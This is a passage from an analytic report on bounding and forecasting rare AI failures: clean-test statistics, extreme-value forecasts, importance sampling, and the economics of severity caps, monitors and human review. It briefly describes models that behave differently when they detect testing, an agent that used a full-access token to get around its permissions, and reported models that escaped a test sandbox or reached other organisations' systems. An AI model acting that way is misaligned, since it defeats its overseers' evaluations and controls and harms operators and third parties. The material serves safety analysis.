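The bound applies only to the version the developer tested. A developer may retrain its model, rewrite the model's instructions or give it new tools every few weeks, and strictly speaking, each change resets the count of clean tests to zero. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the old evidence still counts after a change. After 69 million clean miles with one version of a car's software, an assessor who is 99% sure that the next version is no worse needs another 19 million miles. An assessor who is only 80% sure needs another 170 million, more than the first version needed, because there is no direct evidence that the new version meets the original goal.

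Finally, the bound holds only if the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Ordinary software in Volkswagen's diesel cars broke this assumption by recognising emissions tests and reducing pollution only while they lasted. An AI model that can tell a test from real use could pass any number of tests and still fail in service. If it mistakes one test in a thousand for real use, only 3,000 of three million clean tests show how it behaves when it thinks the use is real. A developer who doesn't know how often the model recognises a test can't calculate a bound.

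### Tasks with several steps

Some serious failures would require an AI agent to complete several steps, such as finding a password, logging in to another computer and copying itself there. Developers can test each step separately by starting the agent from a prepared state. Even with a clean record, meaning the agent never succeeded in these tests, the risk in live use also depends on how many attempts it gets and what it keeps after a failed one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out how much these two factors matter.

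Let the task have k steps, let the agent succeed at each with probability p, and let it make B attempts in total, counting every try at a single step. If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a run can start at roughly B points and succeeds with probability p^k from each, so the chance of completing the task is about

B × p^k.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to place them, so the chance is about

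(B × p)^k / k!.

With p = 0.01, k = 3 and B = 50, these are 0.00005 and about 0.02. The second approximation is accurate only when B × p is small, and here B × p is 0.5. The exact chance is 0.014, which is still nearly 300 times the chance when failures erase progress.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their method to a 2024 evaluation in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four steps. If the chance of success at every step were 8.8%, forty straight failures would have a probability of 2.5%. Using that 2.5% threshold, they calculated that before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, the agent could make at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only ten if it keeps its progress.

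The difference grows with the number of attempts. To keep the risk below one in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-step task, a developer needs about 1,200 clean results if failures erase progress and 16 million if they don't. Many agents fall between these cases because they keep some of their progress. An agent that has found a password, for example, still has it after a failed login. An operator can move closer to the safer first case by replacing passwords and wiping the agent's files after each failure, but only if someone notices the failure.

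All these figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in live use than when tested from the prepared states, whatever has happened before, and that it can't skip a step. A shared cause of success across steps would break the first assumption. Suppose that in 1% of deployments the agent has a method that works at every step, and that in the rest it always fails. Separate tests of two steps would each show a 1% success rate, suggesting a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both, when the true chance is 1 in 100.

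### Bounding how often failures occur, but not how severe they are

A clean test record contains no failures, so it can't be used to estimate how severe the worst failures could be. Suppose two agents each pass three million tests. One can only draft emails, and the other can delete a company's database and its backups. Both have the same upper bound on their failure rate, one in a million runs.

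Even when an agent fails a test, the result may reveal little about how severe the same failure would be in production. Deleting a test database does no harm, and in the PocketOS case the loss depended on whether Railway could recover the data. Near-failures may give some warning of worse failures, but only if testers record what could have happened next.

Records that contain failures can also mislead if they give only a total. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should brake. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor brakes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if the monitor had missed a danger all four times. They show that analysts who try to interpret such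 a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even a log that separates the two kinds of error doesn't record how much harm each error did.

To turn a bound on frequency into a bound on loss, an operator needs a maximum severity. If no failure can cost more than L, then after n clean runs the expected loss per run is at most 3L/n, with the same 95% confidence. Keeping it below an acceptable amount b therefore takes

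n = 3L/b

clean runs. The table sets b at one cent.

| Largest possible loss | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3 million |
| $1 million | 300 million |
| $1 billion | 300 billion |
| No maximum | no number is enough |

Using the average loss per failure instead of L would require fewer runs, but that average can't be estimated from a clean record and may not even be finite. Staged release can add runs from real use, though 300 billion runs would take 300 days even at a billion a day. Capping the largest possible loss at $1 million instead of $1 billion reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 1,000.

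## Can a model's worst failures be forecast from small tests?

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed or failed, so a prompt on which a language model nearly failed counts the same as one on which failure was almost impossible. A language model picks its words partly at random, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a failure, even when the one answer a tester sees is harmless. Testers can measure that probability for each test prompt and use the highest values to forecast the highest probability among the far larger number of prompts in live use.

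*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting a model's worst failures from small tests, and tries it on Anthropic's models. Most forecasts of how likely the worst prompt was to cause a failure were within a factor of ten of the true probability, but some were far off. In 2026 other researchers found ways to measure these probabilities with less computation, and a way to train models so that their failures are easier to forecast.

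### From test scores to a forecast

Jones and colleagues call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Their forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure p for each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. A fraction of about i/(m + 1) of all prompts should exceed the i-th highest score.
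4. Fit a straight line to those ten points, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ.
5. For n prompts in live use, set S to 1/n, solve for the score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The score can take any value, so extending the line never produces a probability above 1. A straight line on this scale means every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln p by the same factor.

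Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line puts the probability of failure at 1 in 10⁸ for the top hundredth of prompts and 1 in 10⁶ for the top thousandth. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces it by another quarter, to 4.5, then about 3.4, then about 2.5. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore fail about once in 2,400 attempts, and the worst of a million about once in 340. If the developer had asked each test prompt once, all 1,000 answers would almost certainly have been harmless.

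The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the largest values in a sample approach one of three standard forms, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel. With location μ and scale β, the fraction above ψ is

S = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β).

Far into the tail, ε is tiny, so S is close to ε and ln S is close to −(ψ − μ)/β, which is a straight line in ψ. The reason given for expecting a Gumbel distribution is an analogy with training, where a language model's prediction error tends to fall as a power of the computing used. Taking the worst of more prompts resembles a longer search. The analogy is a good reason to try the line but doesn't prove that it fits, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts have been.

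### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the main experiment, on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They divided these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and large sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that represented live use. They compared the forecast from the small set with the highest probability of a harmful output in the large set. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save computation, the researchers usually calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of sampling whole answers.

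A second experiment used 100,000 sets of instructions that turned a model into an assistant for sales, medicine and other fields. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. The lognormal method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

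| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Lognormal method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest probability on any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest probability under any instructions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of instructions above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

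An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a forecast that far off would be 1 in 200 or 1 in 500,000. The lognormal method's error of 2.4 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 250. An operator who multiplies the forecast by the loss from a failure gets an expected loss that is wrong by the same factor.

The errors vary widely around this average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the extreme-value forecasts of the highest misuse probability were within a factor of ten. If that share and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. The method doesn't give a margin of error, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether a forecast is close or far off.

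Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the extreme-value method's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the lognormal method's by only 0.08. The extreme-value method also underestimated the highest misuse probability less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the lognormal method. An underestimate is usually the worse error because it makes a dangerous model look safe.

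The very small errors for misaligned choices are less impressive because many of those probabilities were already high in the test set, and a probability near 1 leaves little room for error. When no test probability exceeded 50%, which is when a developer would most want a forecast, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28.

The worst prompt is also only part of the risk, because small chances of failure add up over many prompts. If failures are independent and prompt i has probability pᵢ of causing one, the chance of at least one failure among n prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 10,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, this is about 63%.

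In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used a keyword to check whether each answer contained useful information. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Part of the improvement probably comes from the narrower range of probabilities, since 500 answers are too few to reliably measure a probability far below 1 in 500.

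In all these experiments, the large sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets. Forecasting failures across a billion uses from 1,000 tests means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over that range, but they lacked the resources to check.

### Measuring rare failures by importance sampling

The forecast needs a value of p for every test prompt, and small values take many answers to measure. If a tester estimates p by repeating the prompt, a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p answers, or a million when p is 1 in 10,000.

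Importance sampling needs far fewer answers than sampling from the original model. The tester draws N answers from an altered copy of the model that fails much more often. To correct for the alteration, the tester weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate of p, the original model's probability of failure, is the sum of the failures' weights divided by N.

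Suppose a prompt has two possible failing answers. The original model gives answer A with probability 2 in 100,000 and answer B with probability 8 in 100,000, so the total failure probability p is 1 in 10,000. An altered copy gives A 10% of the time and B 40% of the time. Each failure has a weight of 0.0002, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. About 500 of 1,000 answers from the copy are failures, so the estimate of p is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 0.0001, which is correct. Its standard error is about 3% of p. Sampling from the original model would take 10 million answers to reach the same precision, and 1,000 of its answers would usually contain no failures.

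The reliability of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of altered copy. Another copy might give A half the time but B only once in 100,000 answers. It fails just as often as the first copy, but 99% of the time a sample of 1,000 answers contains no B, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In the remaining 1%, a single B has a weight of 8 and raises the estimate to about 80 times the true value. The estimates are still correct on average.

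In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five openly available models and 313 harmful requests. They made the altered copies by adjusting each model's internal activity so that it refused less often, and searched for the adjustment that gave the steadiest estimates. Their results matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

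The same experiment shows that a single answer reveals little about whether a request can lead to harm. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of requests led to harmful answers. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% led to at least one harmful answer. The 74% figure depends heavily on the accuracy of the AI judge that labelled the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, about 63% of requests would appear to have failed at least once even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

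Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand under the worst rewording. A sample of 10,000 ordinary answers is far too small to check the lower figure, but the general result means that testing one wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

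They then used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set, because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both.

### Failures too rare to observe

Angell and colleagues needed some examples of failure to choose their altered copies, but a tester may have none for a one-in-a-billion failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the altered copy towards a related signal that they can measure at every step. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model, and training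 strengthens the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

To check such estimates, the researchers needed to know the true probabilities. They used harmless stand-ins for failure, mostly the appearance of a particular word in a short text. A language model assigns an exact probability to every next word, so they could add up those probabilities over many texts without waiting for the word to appear. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2.

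The method was tested on word events in 50-token texts from GPT-2. (A token is a word or part of one.) For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Including the training of the altered copy, the method used about 950 times less computation, and the advantage stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy level compared. With 128 samples, the error range containing 95% of estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 15.

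The savings disappear for more common events, because training takes the same amount of computing however common the event is. For one three-word sequence with a probability of 1 in 390, the method used about 59 times as much computing as ordinary sampling. It also needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2 for equally rare single words in texts of the same length. Harder events reduced the savings too, to at most 11-fold when three words all had to appear, in any order. These results show that the method can work, but not that it will work for an agent in live use, where a failure may involve hundreds of steps and many possible routes.

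Other methods approach rare failures gradually. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a numerical score to guide a search through possible texts. When Yang and colleagues ran that method on their word events, it found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common stages. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of happening once the previous ones have. At each stage, the method keeps the cases closest to the event and makes varied copies of them. Parulekar and Liu tested it on very small models, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Some older methods found no examples and estimated the probability as exactly zero.

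The best method depended on how errors were penalised. The paper's own method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, while an older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more. An operator facing a ruinous loss may therefore reasonably prefer a less accurate method that rarely underestimates.

### Training models to fail predictably

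If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting method will not reveal the danger. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, therefore change the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for live use. They forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

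Pursuing this goal alone would be dangerous, because a model can become more predictable by failing more often. In one trial without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore lets through only adjustments that would lower a task's risk score.

In the language-model experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. Attacks optimised to extract the password made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, making the typical error roughly eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

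In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid while avoiding traps. The new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training for better performance reduced it by about as much. The new method did better only after a further statistical correction, reducing the error 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

Both versions of the password model also leaked far less. The forecast covered only the first token of each reply, so a trained model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this in a larger model by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model leaked it in none.

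Their first attempt with real prompts used WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts improved, but the models' replies became useless. Many were just rows of asterisks, which are easy to forecast. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had been applied to the wrong token.

A version designed to change the model as little as possible preserved its normal replies and still improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of real prompts. Squared forecast errors fell by factors of 3.2 on those prompts and 4.4 in the password game, so typical errors roughly halved. The method needs risk scores for large sets of tasks during training, so it saves work mainly when a developer expects to make many later forecasts from small tests.

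### What makes forecasts too high or too low?

Even when the tail is perfectly straight, a forecast from ten scores tends to be slightly too high. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this to the rule that assigns the i-th highest score a rarity of i/(m + 1). On average, the highest scores are rarer on a logarithmic scale than the rule assumes, so the fitted line rises too steeply. This bias is small compared with the errors described below.

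The forecast will be too low if the tests miss a rare kind of prompt that the model handles badly. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of this kind. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the forecast is based only on the other prompts. A million live prompts, however, would include about 100 of this kind. A larger test set helps only if it is large enough to include some.

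If the highest scores rise faster than the line, the tail is heavier than exponential and the forecast is too low. If they level off, perhaps because the probability is approaching its maximum, the forecast is too high.

Forecasts for real prompts have erred in both directions. On toxic prompts from WildChat, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts from 44 test prompts were too low for all eleven models. At the number of live prompts where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size. But in a related analysis of one small model, the average forecast for offensive first words was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct such errors with a fixed safety margin.

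Changes in use can also make the forecast too high or too low, but an attacker looking for weaknesses makes it too low. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by common overall measures and still differ by any amount in their rarest scores. When they tested the password model on only the mildest kind of prompt and then used the other kinds, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8, which roughly doubled the typical error. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during live use, which would let a developer notice gradual changes but would give little warning of a sudden attack.

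A judge that randomly misses half of all failures halves the estimated failure rate, which is a minor error on this scale. False alarms matter much more when failures are rare. If the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimate is about 1,000 times too high. A judge that always misses a particular kind of failure, such as a subtle false statement, is dangerous because the estimate for that kind is zero however many answers the tester samples.

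Jones and colleagues used a fixed sentence as a shortcut, which has a similar effect. A model can express the same harmful information in many ways, so the probability of one sentence is lower than the probability of the failure it represents.

### From the probability of a failure to the harm it does

All these methods start with a failure that someone has already named and can recognise. Importance sampling can reveal unexpected routes to that failure, but it doesn't reveal failures nobody has named. An operator deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know the distribution of harm from every failure, including those nobody thought to test. For example, before April 2026, a tester could have measured how often a coding agent gives dangerous answers about chemistry without learning anything about its chance of deleting PocketOS's database.

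Even for a named failure, the expected loss depends on which tasks fail as well as how often. The expected loss per task is the average of p × L over all tasks, where p is the probability that a task fails and L is the loss if it does. Suppose a coding agent fails on one task in a million, 1% of its tasks involve live data, and a failure costs $1 million on those tasks and nothing on the others. If failures are equally likely on every task, the expected loss is one cent per task. If they all happen on the tasks with live data, it is $1 per task. The overall failure rate is the same in both cases, so an operator who forecasts only that rate could misjudge the expected loss by a factor of 100.

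The forecasting and estimation studies above give probabilities but don't estimate how much real-world harm would result. Schwarzer and Niekum's grid experiment comes closest, because its risk score measures how much reward the agent is expected to lose on each layout compared with the best possible route, though only in a game where the researchers could calculate every consequence.

An operator could try the same method on financial losses by running an agent in a realistic simulation and scoring each task by the logarithm of its expected loss. An exponential tail in the logarithm is a Pareto tail in the loss, so the straight-line fit would imply a tail index of −a.

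Ten scores would be too few to estimate that index well, because the usual standard error would be about a third of the estimate. The operator might not know whether the average loss was finite, as with records of financial losses. The simulation would also have to model the largest losses accurately, including whether a backup works and how far the damage spreads beyond the system.

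## When is an AI system with unbounded failures worth deploying?

Tests and forecasts can give an operator a rough idea of how often an AI system will fail. To decide whether to deploy it, the operator has to weigh those failures against what the system earns. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, consider automation acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the cost of insurance, the cost of control and the risk that remains. Leaving insurance aside, the operator should deploy if

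g > p × E[L] + c,

where g is the gain per task, p is the chance that a task ends in failure, E[L] is the expected loss per failure, and c is the cost of oversight per task.

Suppose an agent saves a company $2 a task, oversight costs $0.50 a task, and one task in 100,000 fails. If the average failure costs $30,000, the expected loss from failures is $0.30 a task, and the company gains an average of $1.20 a task. If the average failure costs $505,000, the expected loss from failures is $5.05 a task, and the company loses an average of $3.55 a task.

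The cost of oversight alone can make an AI system not worth deploying. Suppose a person takes an hour to do a job, at a cost of $150, and checking an agent's attempt takes 12 minutes, or $30. If half of the attempts are good enough to accept, each accepted result requires two checks on average, which cost $60. If only one in six is good enough, the checks cost $180, and it would be cheaper to have a person do the job even if the agent were free.

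### Where the rule breaks down

If a company's losses have a heavy tail, it may have no usable value for E[L]. Suppose the agent's losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $10,000 and a tail index (α) of 0.7, capped at $100 million. The expected loss is then $505,000 per failure, so the agent loses money. But if the company runs a million tasks in its first year, it will see only about ten failures, with a two in three chance that none costs more than $1 million. In such years the average failure costs about $72,000. The company would conclude that it was earning $0.78 a task and would probably expand.

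Without the $100 million maximum, the expected loss would be infinite, and no finite gain could satisfy the rule however rare the failures were.

The rule also ignores the risk of bankruptcy. Suppose the gain is $6 a task instead of $2, so the agent passes by $0.45, and the company has $20 million in reserves. About one failure in 205 costs more than those reserves. At ten failures a year, the chance of at least one such loss within ten years is 39%. The average over many such companies is still positive, but a company that goes bankrupt in its third year loses the gains it would have made in the remaining seven.

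Industries whose failures can kill people set a limit on risk as well as comparing costs and benefits. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer explains that refineries look for a high ratio of benefit to cost when only money is at stake, but reduce the worst safety risks to an acceptable level. Very roughly, the highest risk they routinely accept from one source is a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year. A company could protect its own survival in the same way by refusing any deployment with more than, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a loss beyond its reserves. That limit would rule out the agent in the example, which has about a 1 in 20 chance of such a loss.

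### What is a severity cap worth?

For a Pareto distribution that starts at x_m, the expected loss under a severity cap of M is the area under the curve P(X > x) from zero to M. Up to x_m the curve is flat at 1, which contributes x_m. Integrating the rest gives

E[L] = x_m × [1 + ((M/x_m)^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)].

With α = 0.7, x_m = $10,000 and M = $100 million, (M/x_m)^0.3 is 15.8, the fraction is 49.5, and the expected loss is $505,000. The table compares this loss with those for a lower cap and a lighter tail.

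| Tail index | Expected loss, capped at $100 million | Expected loss, capped at $1 million | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $505,000 | $109,000 | 78% |
| 1.5 | $29,800 | $28,000 | 6% |

The lower cap saves far more under the heavy tail because it applies far more often. One failure in 25 would cost more than $1 million at α = 0.7, but only one in 1,000 would at α = 1.5. For the company that gains $2 a task, the lower cap turns a loss of $3.55 a task into a profit of $0.41 when α is 0.7. At a million tasks a year, the company could spend up to about $400,000 annually on the cap and still break even. At α = 1.5, the same cap saves only $18,000 a year.

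Under either tail, halving the number of failures halves the expected loss. A large enough reduction in failures can also save more than lowering a cap on losses. At α = 0.7, cutting the failure rate to a tenth saves as much as lowering the cap from $100 million to about $142,000. Which one the company should buy depends on their prices.

A cap also helps a company that doesn't know its tail index, because it reduces the harm from a wrong estimate. If α is 0.7 rather than 1.5, the expected loss is 17 times as high with a $100 million cap, but only four times as high with a $1 million cap.

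These figures assume that the cap always works. If the $1 million cap randomly doesn't work in one out of 20 failures, leaving only the $100 million limit, the expected loss at α = 0.7 rises from $109,000 to $129,000, and the cap still provides most of its benefit. But if whatever causes the largest losses also disables the cap, it may provide almost no benefit.

### Ways to cap severity

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can reach. An agent that can only read a database can't delete it, however badly it misjudges a task. But somebody has to work out in advance what each task needs, and the agent will get stuck if they allow too little. An agent may also find a way around its permissions, as PocketOS's agent did when it found a token with full access. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes more deliberate cases. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had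 escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of which went unnoticed for months.

A spending ceiling is easy to set up, but a low one will also stop legitimate work in a busy hour. It limits only the spending it counts, not other damage such as disrupted transactions. A ceiling on each agent also doesn't cap the total, so if 200 agents with $1,000 ceilings make the same mistake, the bill can still reach $200,000. An agent can also overshoot its ceiling when billing data arrive late. At the accounting agent's rate of $830 a minute, an hour's delay would allow an overshoot of about $50,000.

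Operators can also make actions easier to reverse. Xu and colleagues score common actions from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for irreversible:

- reading or searching, 0;
- writing to a file whose earlier versions the system keeps, 0.1;
- deleting something with a way to restore it, 0.7;
- sending an email, 0.8;
- completing a financial transaction, 0.9;
- permanently deleting something, 1.

Railway's 48-hour delay moved deletions by command down this scale. A delay uses storage and is somewhat inconvenient, and it works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the time to notice is exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 hours, 2% of mistakes will be noticed too late. If the mean is 48 hours, as it might be for plausible false records, 37% will be noticed too late.

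With a separate backup, a deletion destroys only the work done since the last copy, though restoring the rest takes time. A backup can't recover leaked secrets or money already sent, and it has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. It also needs regular testing, because it can break without anyone noticing, which reliability engineers call a hidden failure. The engineer writing for MIRI compares such failures to a flat spare tyre, which a driver may not notice until it is needed. If a backup silently breaks once every two years on average, and engineers test and repair it once a year, it will be broken 21% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 2%.

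In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a few users and expands the release only if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many customers one faulty version can harm at once, but it slows the launch. It doesn't limit the harm from any single failure, and rare failures usually won't appear in a short trial.

Murphy and Underwood argue in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* that staged release also suits AI less well than ordinary software. A model's behaviour depends heavily on what its users do, so good evidence may take longer to collect than the release schedule allows. Companies often run several models at once, and these can influence one another, which leaves no stable baseline for comparison. If fixing a fault requires training a new model, that can take months and cost millions of dollars.

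Human approval of irreversible steps is the most flexible cap, because a reviewer can recognise a danger that nobody wrote a rule for. But every request takes staff time, and reviewers get tired when they may see 99,999 harmless requests for each dangerous one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns of the same problem in partly automated cars, where monotony can wear down drivers' attention and many drivers trust the technology too much. Approval can also fail under load if one event makes every agent ask for help at once.

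An automatic monitor can take over some of this work by halting an agent or alerting a person when something looks wrong. But Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* cautions that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor may raise too many alarms for people to handle or miss critical failures. It recommends several layers of control, with the strongest for agents that do high-stakes work, take irreversible actions and have wide freedom to choose their tools.

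A company also needs a release process that blocks agents with a missing cap. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) scores an agent out of 100 on its behaviour, its instructions and other context, its legal compliance, and the company's control over it. If the scores are 95, 95, 95 and 20, the geometric mean that Bousetouane uses is 64. That is lower than the ordinary average of 76, but an agent with almost no controls could still pass a threshold of 60. Bousetouane therefore lists defects that block release regardless of the average, such as a breach of the rules on tool use. A company could add an untested backup or an unlimited access token to that list. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software calculates the score, but the case for a veto doesn't depend on that software.

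### Error budgets

Engineers who run online services often use an error budget to decide how much failure to accept. A service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Engineers keep releasing changes until those minutes run out, then stop and work on reliability. The budget lets people who want new features and people who want stability agree on a rule in advance, and it discourages spending on reliability that customers wouldn't notice.

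A budget measured in minutes counts every minute equally, however much damage occurs in it. PocketOS's nine-second deletion would have used about 0.3% of a month's budget. The 30-hour outage that followed would have used nearly 42 months of budget, but by then the budget could no longer prevent the loss. A theft of data or money may cause no downtime. An operator could therefore stay within its budget for years even though its agent could still ruin the business.

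A budget counted in dollars instead of minutes would give large losses their proper weight, but a heavy tail would still make it misleading. With α = 0.7 and a $100 million cap, ten failures a year cost an average of $5.05 million in total. In about seven years out of eight, no single failure costs that much, so the company will usually seem to have money to spare. If it treats this ordinary luck as a reason to give its agents broader permissions, it raises the maximum loss.

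Operators may do better to budget for near misses. An operator could count every event in which only one safeguard prevented an agent from causing an irreversible loss, such as a deletion that somebody reversed just before the 48-hour recovery period ended. Near misses should be more common than losses, so the operator could respond to a rise in them before a large loss occurs.

Any such budget requires someone to monitor the system. Murphy and Underwood note that alerts need a stable measure of quality, which is hard to define for a model that answers open-ended questions. They cite a 2024 survey in which half of machine-learning practitioners did not monitor their models' performance in production.

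### Pricing losses from execution records

Reviewing every action would remove much of the benefit of automation, so Xu and colleagues tried to work out which runs are worth reviewing. They used 25,000 simulated runs and 1,000 real records of coding agents at work. Each record, or trace, lists the actions an agent took. The researchers attached an invented customer to each real trace, with assets at risk and a cost of review, and calculated an expected loss in four steps:

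1. Sort each action into a type, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting.
2. Score its risk by multiplying its irreversibility by a weighted sum of four other factors: how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the run it happened, and how clearly the records would link it to any harm.
3. Combine the scores into one figure for the run, R, giving extra weight to the riskiest actions.
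4. Convert R into a probability of loss, 1/(1 + e^(3−6R)), and multiply by the size of the loss.

The risk score multiplies the other factors by irreversibility, so an action that changes nothing scores zero. In one worked example, an agent repairs some code and then updates a live database. Most of its ten actions only read files. Editing the code scores 0.08, and updating the database without a trial run scores 0.62. The overall risk score, R, is 0.29, which gives a 22% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

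Review is worthwhile when it prevents more expected loss than it costs. Xu and colleagues put the cost of one review at $20 for read-only work, $45 for customer support, $80 for coding and $220 for finance. An $80 review of the database update would pay for itself if it prevented just over 1% of the expected loss.

The table compares this rule with two others on the real traces. Xu and colleagues report that their rule cut the average loss in the worst 5% of runs by 72%, which implies that this average was about $11,000 without review.

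| When a person steps in | Share of runs | Average loss in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | about $11,000 |
| Whenever the agent deletes, pays or changes a database | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Whenever a panel of AI models recommends it | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| Whenever review prevents more expected loss than it costs | 18.8% | $3,069 |

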